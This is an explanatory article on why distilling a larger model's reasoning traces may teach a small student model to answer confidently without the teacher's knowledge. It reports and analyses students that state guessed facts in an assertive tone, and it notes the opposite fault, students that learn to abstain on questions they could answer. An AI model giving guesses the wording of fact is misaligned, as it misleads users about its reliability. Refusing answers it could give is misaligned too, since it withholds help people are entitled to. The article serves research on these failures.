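# How distilling reasoning traces can teach a small model to answer confidently without the teacher's knowledge

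## Reasoning traces, distillation and what a model knows

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller language model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. Since 2025 that output has often included reasoning traces, the text a model writes to work out an answer before giving it. Students that learn from these traces get much better at mathematics and programming. But the traces also state facts that the teacher has stored and the student has not. One argument is that a student trained to write this way learns to state facts whether or not it has stored them.

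Suppose both models are asked on what date the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed. The teacher has the date stored. In its trace, it writes that the dam failed in early June 1976, while the reservoir was filling for the first time, and it correctly answers "5 June 1976". The student has never stored the date, but it has learned from thousands of the teacher's traces to write one in the same form. It writes that the dam was in Idaho and failed during the spring snowmelt, in May 1978. It then answers "17 May 1978", which is wrong, and nothing in the wording marks the answer as a guess.

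### How facts get into the weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of this adjustment happens during pre-training, when the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each position in the text, the training procedure changes the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns the date of a dam failure because many documents mention it and each mention pushes the weights in the same direction. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers added fictional facts to the pre-training text and tracked their probabilities. Knowledge of a fact built up through many small updates, whose effects faded unless the fact appeared again.

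How often a fact appears in the pre-training data therefore strongly affects whether a model learns it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted, for each trivia question, the pre-training documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so the team also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions that had few, because the original model had mostly got those wrong already.

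A model's size also limits how much it can know. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, treat a fact as a triple of name, attribute and value; one of their examples is the Teton Dam and its collapse date. They trained models from scratch on synthetic biographies and calculated how many bits of this information the weights must hold. The models held about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, more than their estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Real training text is much messier than these biographies. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of twenty.

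Measurements on real models are consistent with this. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put 1,311 questions of graded obscurity to 93 open-weight models (models with published weights), from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though reasoning scores at a given size have risen quickly. Li's explanation is that reasoning is a procedure, which better training can fit into fewer weights, whereas a fact such as a founding year can't be derived from anything else and has to be stored. Letting a model reason before it answered raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average across 30 paired comparisons, and did not help on the most obscure questions.

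### Fine-tuning and two kinds of distillation

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pre-trained model on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a text $y$ that the model should learn to produce. Trace distillation is supervised fine-tuning in which the teacher wrote $y$, trace and answer together:

1. The developer collects prompts, samples a trace and an answer from the teacher for each, and usually throws out the bad ones.
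2. The student takes in the prompt and the teacher's text up to some position, and assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The training procedure looks up the probability of the token the teacher actually wrote there, and adjusts the student's weights to raise it.

The quantity that step 3 drives down is the next-token loss, which *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) gives in condensed form as the standard objective for such students:

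$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the teacher's tokens before position $t$. The sum includes the loss on every token in the same way, whether the token is a year or a comma. If the year in the dam example is one token, a student that gives "1976" a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 there. Once training has raised the probability to 50%, the loss is 0.7.

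The teacher's text is only a sample. Behind it, at each position, lies a whole distribution of probabilities, $p_T$, which one can compare with the student's, $p_S$. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it comes in two directions:

$$\text{forward: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

$$\text{reverse: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v) \log \frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

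The sums run over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Forward KL weights the differences in log-probability by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL weights them by the student's. Forward KL also equals the cross-entropy between teacher and student minus the teacher's entropy, an identity that *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) uses to analyse training runs. Training the student doesn't change the teacher's entropy, so lowering the expected next-token loss on unfiltered text sampled from the teacher is equivalent to lowering forward KL.

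The direction of the KL divergence matters when the student cannot match the teacher everywhere. Forward KL penalizes the student for giving low probability to continuations the teacher rates as likely, and reverse KL penalizes it for giving high probability to continuations the teacher rates as unlikely. Suppose the teacher splits its probability evenly between two continuations and the student puts 99% on one of them. Forward KL is then 1.61 and reverse KL is 0.64. If the student puts 99.9% on that continuation, forward KL rises to 2.76, while reverse KL rises only to 0.69. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) uses the common labels, calling forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

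Trace distillation has a well-known weakness. During training the student only ever continues the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, mistakes included. On-policy distillation is meant to repair this mismatch, which Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, call by its usual name, exposure bias. The student writes a complete response to the prompt. The teacher writes nothing. At every position of the student's text it supplies its own next-token probabilities, and training lowers the reverse KL between the two models, averaged over positions:

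$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad y \text{ written by the student}$$

Training changes only the student's weights. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that reverse KL is the default in on-policy distillation. But the KL direction can be chosen separately from who writes the text. For instance, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied reverse KL in *Beyond Imitation* to recorded solutions that a checker had already verified.

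### The standard case: DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-documented example of trace distillation comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model built on a base of 671 billion parameters, and six much smaller students. The training set for the students is usually put at 800,000 samples, and the paper's own table bears this out, with a total of 804,745:

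| Domain | Samples | Share of samples | Average tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 |

DeepSeek produced the reasoning samples, roughly the first four rows, by sampling several responses to each prompt from a partly trained version of R1 and keeping only the correct ones. It also dropped traces that mixed languages or were hard to read.

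The table has no separate row for factual questions, which are somewhere in the general part, along with writing, translation and questions about the model itself. For this part, DeepSeek reused portions of the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek-V3, a sister model that answers without a long trace. For some tasks, it prompted V3 to write out a chain of thought first. General samples are also short and supply about 6% of the tokens, calculated from the table, so nearly all of a student's training is on mathematics and code.

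The students were six existing open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek fine-tuned each for two to three passes over the data. It did not follow this with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), although it acknowledges in the paper that doing so could have improved the models substantially. They are a convenient case because any change in them came from imitation alone.

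All six got the same data, whatever each had stored beforehand. The filter on the reasoning samples checked that the teacher was right, which is a different matter from whether a 1.5-billion-parameter student could have known what the teacher knew. Nor does the recipe offer much chance to catch up. A fact that occurs in a single trace comes past the student two or three times, against the 100 to 1,000 exposures in the experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li. (Their models started from random weights, so the comparison is a loose one.)

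Developers and hobbyists were still collecting traces for this purpose in 2026. *SoFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, cites public datasets of about a million traces each from the large open models GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5. These datasets show that training data is available, but not which of the year's small models rely on trace distillation alone. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups the earlier Qwen3 reasoning models below 32 billion parameters with DeepSeek's students. Large developers have also adopted the on-policy variant, and Tang and Yang cite Gemini and Qwen as examples.

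### Measuring what a model knows

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Abstention is declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The confidence may be a number the model states or a probability that researchers compute from its output.

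The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compare, in each bin $B_m$, the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \,\big|\, \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \,\big|$$

If a model gives every answer 90% confidence and 60% of them are right, its calibration error is 0.3. A model can have a low error without knowing much. One that is right 5% of the time and gives every answer 5% confidence has an error of zero.

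Researchers test which facts a model has stored with closed-book tests, which it must answer without documents or a search engine. Two common ones in the literature on distilled models are TriviaQA and SimpleQA, both described by Yao and colleagues. TriviaQA began as a reading test that supplied a passage with each question, but the closed-book version omits the passages. Its validation set has 17,944 questions. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions and is much harder, because its makers picked questions adversarially against GPT-4's answers. Both tests need careful grading. For example, the listed answer to one TriviaQA question is "Abode of Peace", and a strict string comparison would mark "Brunei" wrong even though it names the same country. Yao and colleagues therefore used another language model to judge the answers.

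Their results also show that, before distillation, the student models knew most of the common facts that the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, knew, but only a small part of the rare ones. On TriviaQA, which tests more common facts, R1 scored 79.0%, Qwen2.5-14B 64.3% and Llama-3.1-8B 63.2%. On SimpleQA, which tests rarer ones, R1 scored 28.5%, Qwen 5.1% and Llama 7.2%.

Accuracy on such tests, however, doesn't distinguish abstentions from wrong answers. Li had a judge label most responses as correct, refusal or wrong, but his headline score gives refusals and wrong answers the same zero. On that score, Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8. Li doubts that the model lost so many facts; the later versions decline to answer far more often.

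### Forgetting a fact and never having had it

If a student model gave the right date for the dam collapse before distillation and gets it wrong afterward, this is factual forgetting, but the fact may still be in its weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment that wrote new facts into a model over twenty rounds. Facts that the model could no longer answer questions about still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability gain from their original training. Many of the wrong answers contained material from a fact written later, which looks more like a failure to retrieve the old fact than a loss of it.

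Alternatively, the student may never have known the date. If it never produces the right answer before fine-tuning, however often it is sampled, the date is an unknown fact for that student, and there is nothing to forget. Fine-tuning can still change how it responds to the question. If it used to reply "I don't know" and now replies "17 May 1978", it is answering without knowledge, and its accuracy on the question remains zero.

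Forgetting lowers a score on SimpleQA or TriviaQA, but a switch from abstaining to guessing can leave it unchanged, so a fall in accuracy after distillation is weak evidence that a student has learned to guess. Forgetting probably does not fully explain such falls. Yao and colleagues compared how far different training methods move the weights and concluded that forgetting alone could not account for the hallucinations of reasoning models. The argument about better-informed teachers concerns answering without knowledge, so testing it requires a record of what the student could answer before training and a count of abstentions separate from wrong answers.

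## Why copying a better-informed teacher should teach guessing

Trace distillation is a form of behavior cloning, which trains a model to reproduce a demonstrator's actions given the same input. Here the demonstrator is the teacher and its actions are words. Behavior cloning works well when the demonstrator and the learner have the same information. When the demonstrator has more information, the learner can still copy how it acts but not the reasons for its actions, so the learner ends up choosing more or less at random.

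### Imitation with hidden information

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game played on a row of doors. The first door opens only with a fixed code and gives 1 point. The others need no code. One of them, chosen at random each round, gives 2 points, and opening any of the rest loses 2. The teacher can see which door gives 2 points and always opens it, so the student never sees the code entered. The student can't see which door is the good one, so the best it can do by imitation is open one of the uncoded doors at random. With four doors in total, it loses two-thirds of a point per round on average, while a player who had learned the code would score 1 point every round.

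Weihs and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that training minimizes the cross-entropy between student and teacher, and that the student can adopt any policy that depends only on what it sees. In each situation, the best student then follows the average of the teacher's policy across all situations that look the same to the student.

The same algebra covers a language model that copies text. Let $h$ stand for something the teacher has stored and the student has not, such as a date, and take everything as conditional on the prompt and the text so far. The teacher writes $y$ with probability $P(y \mid h)$. The student has to use a single distribution $p_S(y)$ whatever $h$ is, so its expected loss is

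$$-\sum_h P(h) \sum_y P(y \mid h) \log p_S(y) \;=\; -\sum_y P(y) \log p_S(y)$$

with

$$P(y) = \sum_h P(y \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so the ideal student has $p_S = P$. One way to sample from $P(y)$ is to draw a value of $h$ at random, in proportion to its plausibility, and then write what the teacher would have written if that value were true. A student that imitates perfectly produces the same texts with the same frequencies, so it behaves as if it had guessed the missing fact and then treated the guess as something it had looked up.

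(The date of a dam failure isn't random, of course. But the student meets many questions about obscure events that look alike to it and have different answers, and $P(h)$ is the spread of those answers.)

By 2021, AI alignment researchers were making this argument about models like GPT-3, with people as the demonstrators. A person who knows a fact doesn't need to ask about it, so a model that imitates this person won't ask either, even when it should. The output doesn't reveal the problem, because the model words a guess the same way as a fact it remembers. The argument also applies when the student lacks skill rather than facts. A teacher that is good at mental arithmetic may write down a product without showing the steps, and a student that is worse at arithmetic can learn to skip the same steps and get the product wrong. A large share of DeepSeek's training set is mathematics, so this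 could happen in many places.

Long texts can make this problem worse. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) examines sequence models that choose actions by predicting what an expert would do next. If the expert had hidden information, the model learns to treat the expert's past actions as evidence about that information. When the model is used, the past actions are its own, but it still treats them as evidence. The paper calls the resulting errors delusions and says they do not arise when there is no hidden information.

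A reasoning trace has the same structure. In the teacher's traces, an early remark about the season is a good clue to the date that follows, because the teacher knew both. In the Teton Dam example, the student made up its remark about the spring snowmelt, but the remark makes May a likely month, so the student's answer still follows sensibly from the trace.

### Schulman and Goldberg on fine-tuned chatbots

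The argument found a wider audience in the spring of 2023, when many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's output. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, presented it in a talk at Berkeley. Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* dates the talk to 19 April.

According to The Decoder, Schulman described a language model as holding a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that operates on this graph and outputs text. If the training data contain a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi", a fact already in the graph, the model learns to output what it has stored. If they contain a question about the spin-off film on Han Solo with the answer "Solo", and the graph does not hold that title, the model learns to name a film when it has no title to retrieve, even though the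 answer in the data is correct. Training on wrong answers can have the opposite effect and teach a model to withhold information.

Schulman applied this to small models trained on the output of larger ones, such as Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had made a month earlier by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by GPT-3.5. He predicted that such a model would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more often. As The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models* explains, no one knows exactly which facts LLaMA has stored, so thousands of the examples could have answers it doesn't know. It may memorize those answers or, worse, learn to answer questions even when it doesn't know the answer. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) tested the prediction on small models.

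The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) made the argument at more length that same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He limited it to requests that a model must answer from stored knowledge, such as a question about the common causes of flu. It does not apply to summaries, where the supplied text contains the facts, or to stories, which are meant to be invented.

Goldberg distinguished two cases for questions of fact. If the model has stored the answer, supervised training strengthens the link between the question and the stored fact, as the developer wants. If it has not, training pushes it to produce the answer anyway. The model may simply memorize the pair, which is harmless but of little use, since fine-tuning is meant to change how the model handles new questions. Or it may generalize and learn to make things up. In Goldberg's phrase, supervised training "teaches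 the model to lie". One reader objected in the comments that it was unclear how a model could learn to lie from true answers, but the argument doesn't depend on false data, because a true answer can still be a guess for the model that learns to write it.

Goldberg wrote that the argument "provably holds", which is too strong. We can prove algebraically that an ideal imitator averages over what it can't see, but whether real models generalize in the harmful way is an empirical question.

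His passage on distillation also describes the opposite fault. The student learns when to abstain by copying the teacher's abstentions, which reflect gaps in the teacher's knowledge. If the teacher answers "I don't know" to a question the student could have answered, the student learns to withhold the answer. This matters most when the two models come from different developers and were pre-trained on different data. It should be fairly rare when the teacher is hundreds of times the student's size.

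Both men saw reinforcement learning as the remedy. It scores answers the model writes itself, so low scores for wrong answers can teach the model to guess less, whereas imitation gives no feedback on the model's own guesses. Goldberg noted that if a model never says "I don't know", reinforcement learning has no such answers to reward, so the model first needs supervised training on some examples of abstaining.

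### A worked example

Suppose a teacher has stored the answers to 90 of 100 questions and responds "I don't know" to the other ten. The student has stored 30 of those 90 answers and none of the other ten. After distillation, it answers and abstains on the same questions as the teacher, so it gives its 30 stored answers and guesses on 60 more questions. If 5% of its guesses are right, it gets 3 of those 60. The table compares this student with one that has stored the same facts but states only those.

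| | Copying student | Honest student |
|---|---|---|
| Answers stated | 90 | 30 |
| Right | 33 | 30 |
| Wrong | 57 | 0 |
| Abstentions | 10 | 70 |
| Accuracy over all 100 questions | 33% | 30% |
| Accuracy when it answers | 37% | 100% |

On a test that counts only correct answers, the copying student beats the honest student by three lucky guesses. If the test also deducted a point for each wrong answer, the copying student would score −24 and the honest student 30. The teacher is right every time it answers, so a user who has learned to trust its confident tone would be badly misled by the same tone in the student.

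The number of wrong answers depends on how much more the teacher knows than the student. If the student had stored 80 of the teacher's 90 answers, it would guess only ten times and make nine or ten mistakes. If this argument is right, a given student should do worse with a better-informed teacher, as long as that teacher also abstains less.

The assumption that the student abstains on the right questions is optimistic. The student can learn to abstain on the kinds of questions the teacher tends not to know, but if it can't recognize them, its ten abstentions will be roughly random, and on average three will be on facts it has stored.

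### Why the wording survives and the fact does not

In the example, the student copies the teacher's tendency to answer but not its answers, because the answers vary from one trace to the next and the tendency to answer hardly does.

If a student trains on a large set of traces about obscure historical events, nearly all of them will state a date in a flat declarative sentence. At the positions where that sentence begins, almost every example therefore pushes the student's weights in the same direction. The year itself varies from trace to trace (1976, 1931, 1889) and depends on facts that the student can't see. Learning one of these years helps little with the next question, though training can still teach the student the general range, such as that dam failures tend to fall in the nineteenth or twentieth century.

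Suppose that, on a new question, the student assigns 99% to a declarative opening and 5% to each of twenty plausible years. Its expected loss is then about 0.06 for the opening and 3.0 for the year. Training on other questions will hardly reduce the loss on the year, because the student would need the fact itself. Two sampled answers to the question have a 98% chance of both sounding certain, but only a 5% chance of naming the same year. Repeated sampling would therefore reveal the uncertainty in the student's probabilities, but a user who reads a single answer doesn't see it.

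Ted Sanders gave a similar explanation for invented web links in a discussion on the Alignment Forum. Link formats are common and easy to learn, so a model confidently starts writing a link. The details are hard to memorize, and by the time the model reaches them, a guessed link is more probable than one that breaks off after the first few characters.

A student can also learn to write phrases like "wait" or "let me check" as often as its teacher does, however likely the student itself is to be wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measured this kind of backtracking in the model Qwen3-8B, which backtracked 11.9 times per thousand tokens before training. After fine-tuning on 40,000 traces from a larger model, Kimi K3, its rate fell to 0.27, close to the 0.23 in the traces. One possible reason the teacher backtracked so little is that it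 had seen the recorded product of each reaction. The prompt also asked it for a concise trace, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The student may therefore have learned to write like a model that had seen the answer, though it had no such help. Backtracking is only a rough proxy for doubt, however, and solving a chemistry problem is different from recalling a fact.

A related finding concerns self-distillation, where a model serves as its own teacher. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that this can suppress the model's expressions of uncertainty while it reasons, and warned that the model might then give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence.

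### Three propositions about a privileged teacher

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most formal version of the argument. It analyzes on-policy self-distillation, in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees privileged context, such as a worked solution. The student writes a response that ends with a stated confidence, such as "Confidence: 0.85", and training lowers the reverse KL between student and teacher at every token, including those stating the confidence.

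Let $X$ be the question, $Z$ the privileged context, and $A$ the reasoning and answer. Let $R$ equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Write $\mu(X)$ for the model's chance of being right without the context and $\mu_T(X,Z)$ for its chance with it. The entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is, and the conditional mutual information $I(R;Z \mid X)$ measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $R$ when $X$ is already known. The propositions are as follows.

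1. Assume $I(R;Z \mid X) > 0$, so that the context is informative about correctness. Then no function of $X$ alone equals $\mu_T(X,Z)$. The best prediction of it from $X$, measured by squared error, is $\mu(X)$, and the remaining error is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z) \mid X)] > 0$.
2. Assume $I(A;Z \mid X) > 0$, so that the context is informative about the reasoning. Then the teacher's distribution has lower entropy on average than the distribution of reasoning given only the question: $\mathbb{E}[H(\pi_\theta(A \mid X,Z))] < H(A \mid X)$. Minimizing reverse KL against such a teacher, they add, forces the student's own probabilities to become artificially sharp.
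3. Assume that developers select helpful contexts, so that on average over $Z$ the teacher's chance of being right is at least $\mu(X)$ for every question, and higher for some share of them. Then $\mathbb{E}[\mu_T(X,Z) - \mu(X)] > 0$, and the student learns from a target that is too optimistic.

Proposition 1 alone does not predict overconfidence. It shows that the student can't match the teacher's confidence question by question, and that its best alternative is to state its own success rate, as a calibrated model should. The overconfidence has to come from the selection in proposition 3. The conclusion of that proposition is little more than its assumption averaged over questions, so the main question is whether the assumption holds for a given training set. It almost certainly does for DeepSeek's students, given their much larger teacher and the filter for correct answers.

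In proposition 2 the inequality is a standard result of information theory, but the claim about sharpening does not follow from it. Zhang and colleagues support the claim by pointing out that reverse KL is mode-seeking. That is a fair description when a student faces one target distribution that it can't match. A student that faces several possible targets, one for each context $z$, minimizes its average reverse KL with the normalized geometric mean of the targets $q_z$:

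$$p^*(v) \propto \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_z[\log q_z(v)]\big)$$

Reverse KL need not make the student's distribution sharp. Suppose that two contexts are equally likely. With one, the teacher gives 89% to "1976", 1% to "1978" and 10% to "unknown". With the other, the probabilities for the two years are swapped. The geometric mean gives each year about 33% and "unknown" about 35%. The ordinary average is more concentrated, with 45% for each year and 10% for "unknown". So in this case training with reverse KL would make the student much more likely to abstain than the teacher. This effect depends on the teacher giving "unknown" a substantial probability. If the teacher gives it 0.1% instead of 10%, the student ends up at about 0.5%.

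Trace distillation differs from this setting in two ways. Its teacher is a separate, larger model with an advantage stored in its weights, while the teacher in this setting is a copy of the student with extra text in its prompt. Its student also learns from sampled text, which corresponds to forward KL. The first difference seems harmless because the propositions need information that affects the teacher's output and is hidden from the student, and a stored fact qualifies as well as a worked solution does. A worked solution is easier to study because researchers can add or remove it, which they can't do neatly with everything a larger model has stored.

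The second difference changes the prediction. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove that under forward KL, the best student matches the teacher's next-token distribution averaged over the hidden context, just as in the game with the doors. The entropy of this average is at least as high as the teacher's average entropy. The student's remaining loss equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden context, and no training of the student can remove it. Hossain and colleagues conclude that such training can make a student less certain.

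They also measured how much the hidden context helps. They cut off responses by Qwen3-1.7B to mathematics problems partway through and let the model continue, with or without the reference solution. When the original response had ended in a wrong answer, the model reached the correct answer in 77% of continuations with the solution and 37% without it. When the original response had been right, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher's extra information therefore helped most where the student was failing on its own.

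The theory therefore predicts that trace distillation will produce a student that spreads its probability over many possible answers and states each of them in the teacher's assertive style. A researcher who computes confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens, or from the agreement between repeated samples, could find this student reasonably well calibrated, but it would look badly overconfident to one who judged it by its wording or by a confidence figure that it learned to state from the teacher. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained looked badly overconfident on stated confidence.

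### What has to be true

For the argument to apply to an actual distilled model, at least three things have to be true:

1. The traces state facts that the student has not stored.
2. Training on these traces teaches the student a habit of stating answers, and does not merely add the particular facts to its weights.
3. The habit spreads to questions outside the training data, including those whose answers the student lacks.

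The traces probably contain such facts, since DeepSeek-R1 answers several times as many SimpleQA questions as the models that became its students. It is less clear how many of these facts get into the traces, because most of the text is mathematics and code, and a proof may use few facts that a 14-billion-parameter model hasn't stored. If the argument is right and developers removed every trace containing a fact the student doesn't know, training on the remaining traces should do no harm.

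A single update can make the model both memorize an answer and form a habit of answering. It can raise the probability of "Solo" after the question about Han Solo and also raise the probability of naming a film after any such question. Both changes lower the training loss, so we can't tell from a falling loss which is happening.

The spread to new questions is the most uncertain of the three, because a model may have some internal sign of whether it has stored an answer. Schulman himself thought that language models can estimate this, at least for simple questions. A student could in principle learn to answer when the sign is present and abstain when it is absent. But the teacher answers with the same assurance whether or not the student has stored the fact, so the sign doesn't help the student predict the next token, and training puts no pressure on it to use the sign in deciding whether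 to answer. If earlier training has already taught the student to do this, there may be no pressure to unlearn it when the new data contain few questions of fact. It is hard to settle by argument how a model would behave in that situation.

A rival explanation gives the student's ignorance a smaller role. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that questions students answered correctly before distillation but failed afterward were most common in tasks that require retrieving knowledge. It hypothesizes that the teacher learned to guess during reinforcement learning, where a lucky guess earns a reward and an abstention earns nothing, and that distillation passes this overconfidence on to the student.

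The two explanations are compatible, but they make different predictions. If the habit comes from the teacher's own guessing, a teacher that abstained whenever it was unsure should produce a more careful student. On the knowledge-gap argument, even a perfectly honest teacher produces a student that guesses, because what is honest for the teacher to assert is a guess for the student. An experiment that held the teacher's style fixed and varied only how many of its facts the student had already stored would help to separate them. (The questions in *Distillation Traps and Guards* can't, since the students had known those answers. They are cases of factual forgetting.)

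### Two early objections

Within days, commenters on Goldberg's essay had raised two objections. One was that Schulman's picture seems to leave the knowledge graph fixed while fine-tuning changes only the behavior on top of it. Developers often fine-tune all the weights, which can write the new fact into the graph. A model trained on "Solo" will then have "Solo" stored the next time someone asks, so its answer won't be dishonest. On this view fine-tuning is just more pre-training, which isn't generally thought to teach models to lie.

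The objection is right that fine-tuning can store facts, and Goldberg's essay allows for this when the model memorizes the question and its answer. But the stored title only helps with questions about that film. If the same examples also teach a habit of answering, the habit applies to thousands of other questions whose answers the training data never supplied. Models also tend to learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning, so for some time the student trains on answers it can't yet produce.

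The comparison with pre-training mostly supports the argument. Text on the web comes from people who mostly knew what they were writing about, so a model that learns to predict it is also imitating better-informed demonstrators. The identity $P(y) = \sum_h P(y \mid h)P(h)$ holds for pre-training just as it does for distillation, and models that have only been pre-trained often make up facts. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers may strengthen this existing tendency by making a direct, assertive answer the normal response to a question. Some of the student's guessing therefore comes from pre-training, so experiments have to compare the distilled student with the model it started from.

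The other objection was empirical. In 2022 OpenAI had published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned first on human demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. A commenter pointed out that, in a chart from the paper, which Schulman co-wrote, the models with only supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than both the base models and the models that also had reinforcement learning. If imitation teaches hallucination, the models with only supervised fine-tuning should have hallucinated more than the others.

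The chart, however, shows hallucination rates only for closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a text or answering questions about it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this term for tasks where the output should contain nothing that is missing from the input. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of these cases and GPT-3 in 41%. A model can do well on these tasks without stored facts because the prompt contains everything it needs, and Goldberg had said the argument does not apply to such requests. Open questions, which do require stored knowledge, accounted for 12.4% of the prompts in one of the paper's datasets, but this measure excludes them.

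The same paper has a more relevant result, which neither side of the exchange mentioned. Ouyang and colleagues also tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions with no supplied text, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Specially trained models judged whether each answer was true, and whether it was both true and informative. "I have no comment," for example, counts as true but uninformative. The table shows the results for GPT-3 and for the models with only supervised fine-tuning, each given a prompt with six example questions and answers. The column for true but uninformative answers is the difference between the two published scores.

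| Model | True | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion parameters | 31.2% | 19.3% | 11.9% |
| Supervised, 1.3 billion | 32.4% | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| GPT-3, 6 billion | 22.0% | 18.6% | 3.4% |
| Supervised, 6 billion | 43.6% | 25.3% | 18.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 28.4% | 25.1% | 3.3% |
| Supervised, 175 billion | 51.5% | 27.1% | 24.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the 175-billion-parameter model's share of false answers from 72% to 49%. Almost all of the improvement came from noncommittal answers, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only two points. The 6-billion-parameter model's results moved in the same direction. For the two larger models, then, imitating people produced more caution and no increase in false assertions on questions without a supplied text. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim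 that supervised training teaches models to make things up.

It is weaker evidence about distillation. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, not how it handles obscure facts it never stored. The demonstrations came from contractors, who may well have hedged more than a confident larger model would. The smallest model, which is the closest in size to today's small students, did not become more cautious. Its uninformative answers fell by half after training, while its share of false answers barely changed, from 69% to 68%.

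## Fine-tuning on unknown facts and the loss of known ones

Schulman's prediction concerned training on answers that a model has not stored, but developers rarely know which answers those are. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) identified them for one model by asking it each question 170 times. They then varied how many unknown facts its training data contained. Once the model had learned enough of them, it began to get known facts wrong. Much of the later research on the subject uses their method.

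### Sorting facts by what a model can recall

Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes in a Google model family, in its base form, before any instruction training. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from the public database Wikidata. Both questions and answers are short. For example, the answer to "Where is Benedict located?" is "Hubbard County". Twelve kinds of question were used for training and testing, and seven others for a separate test.

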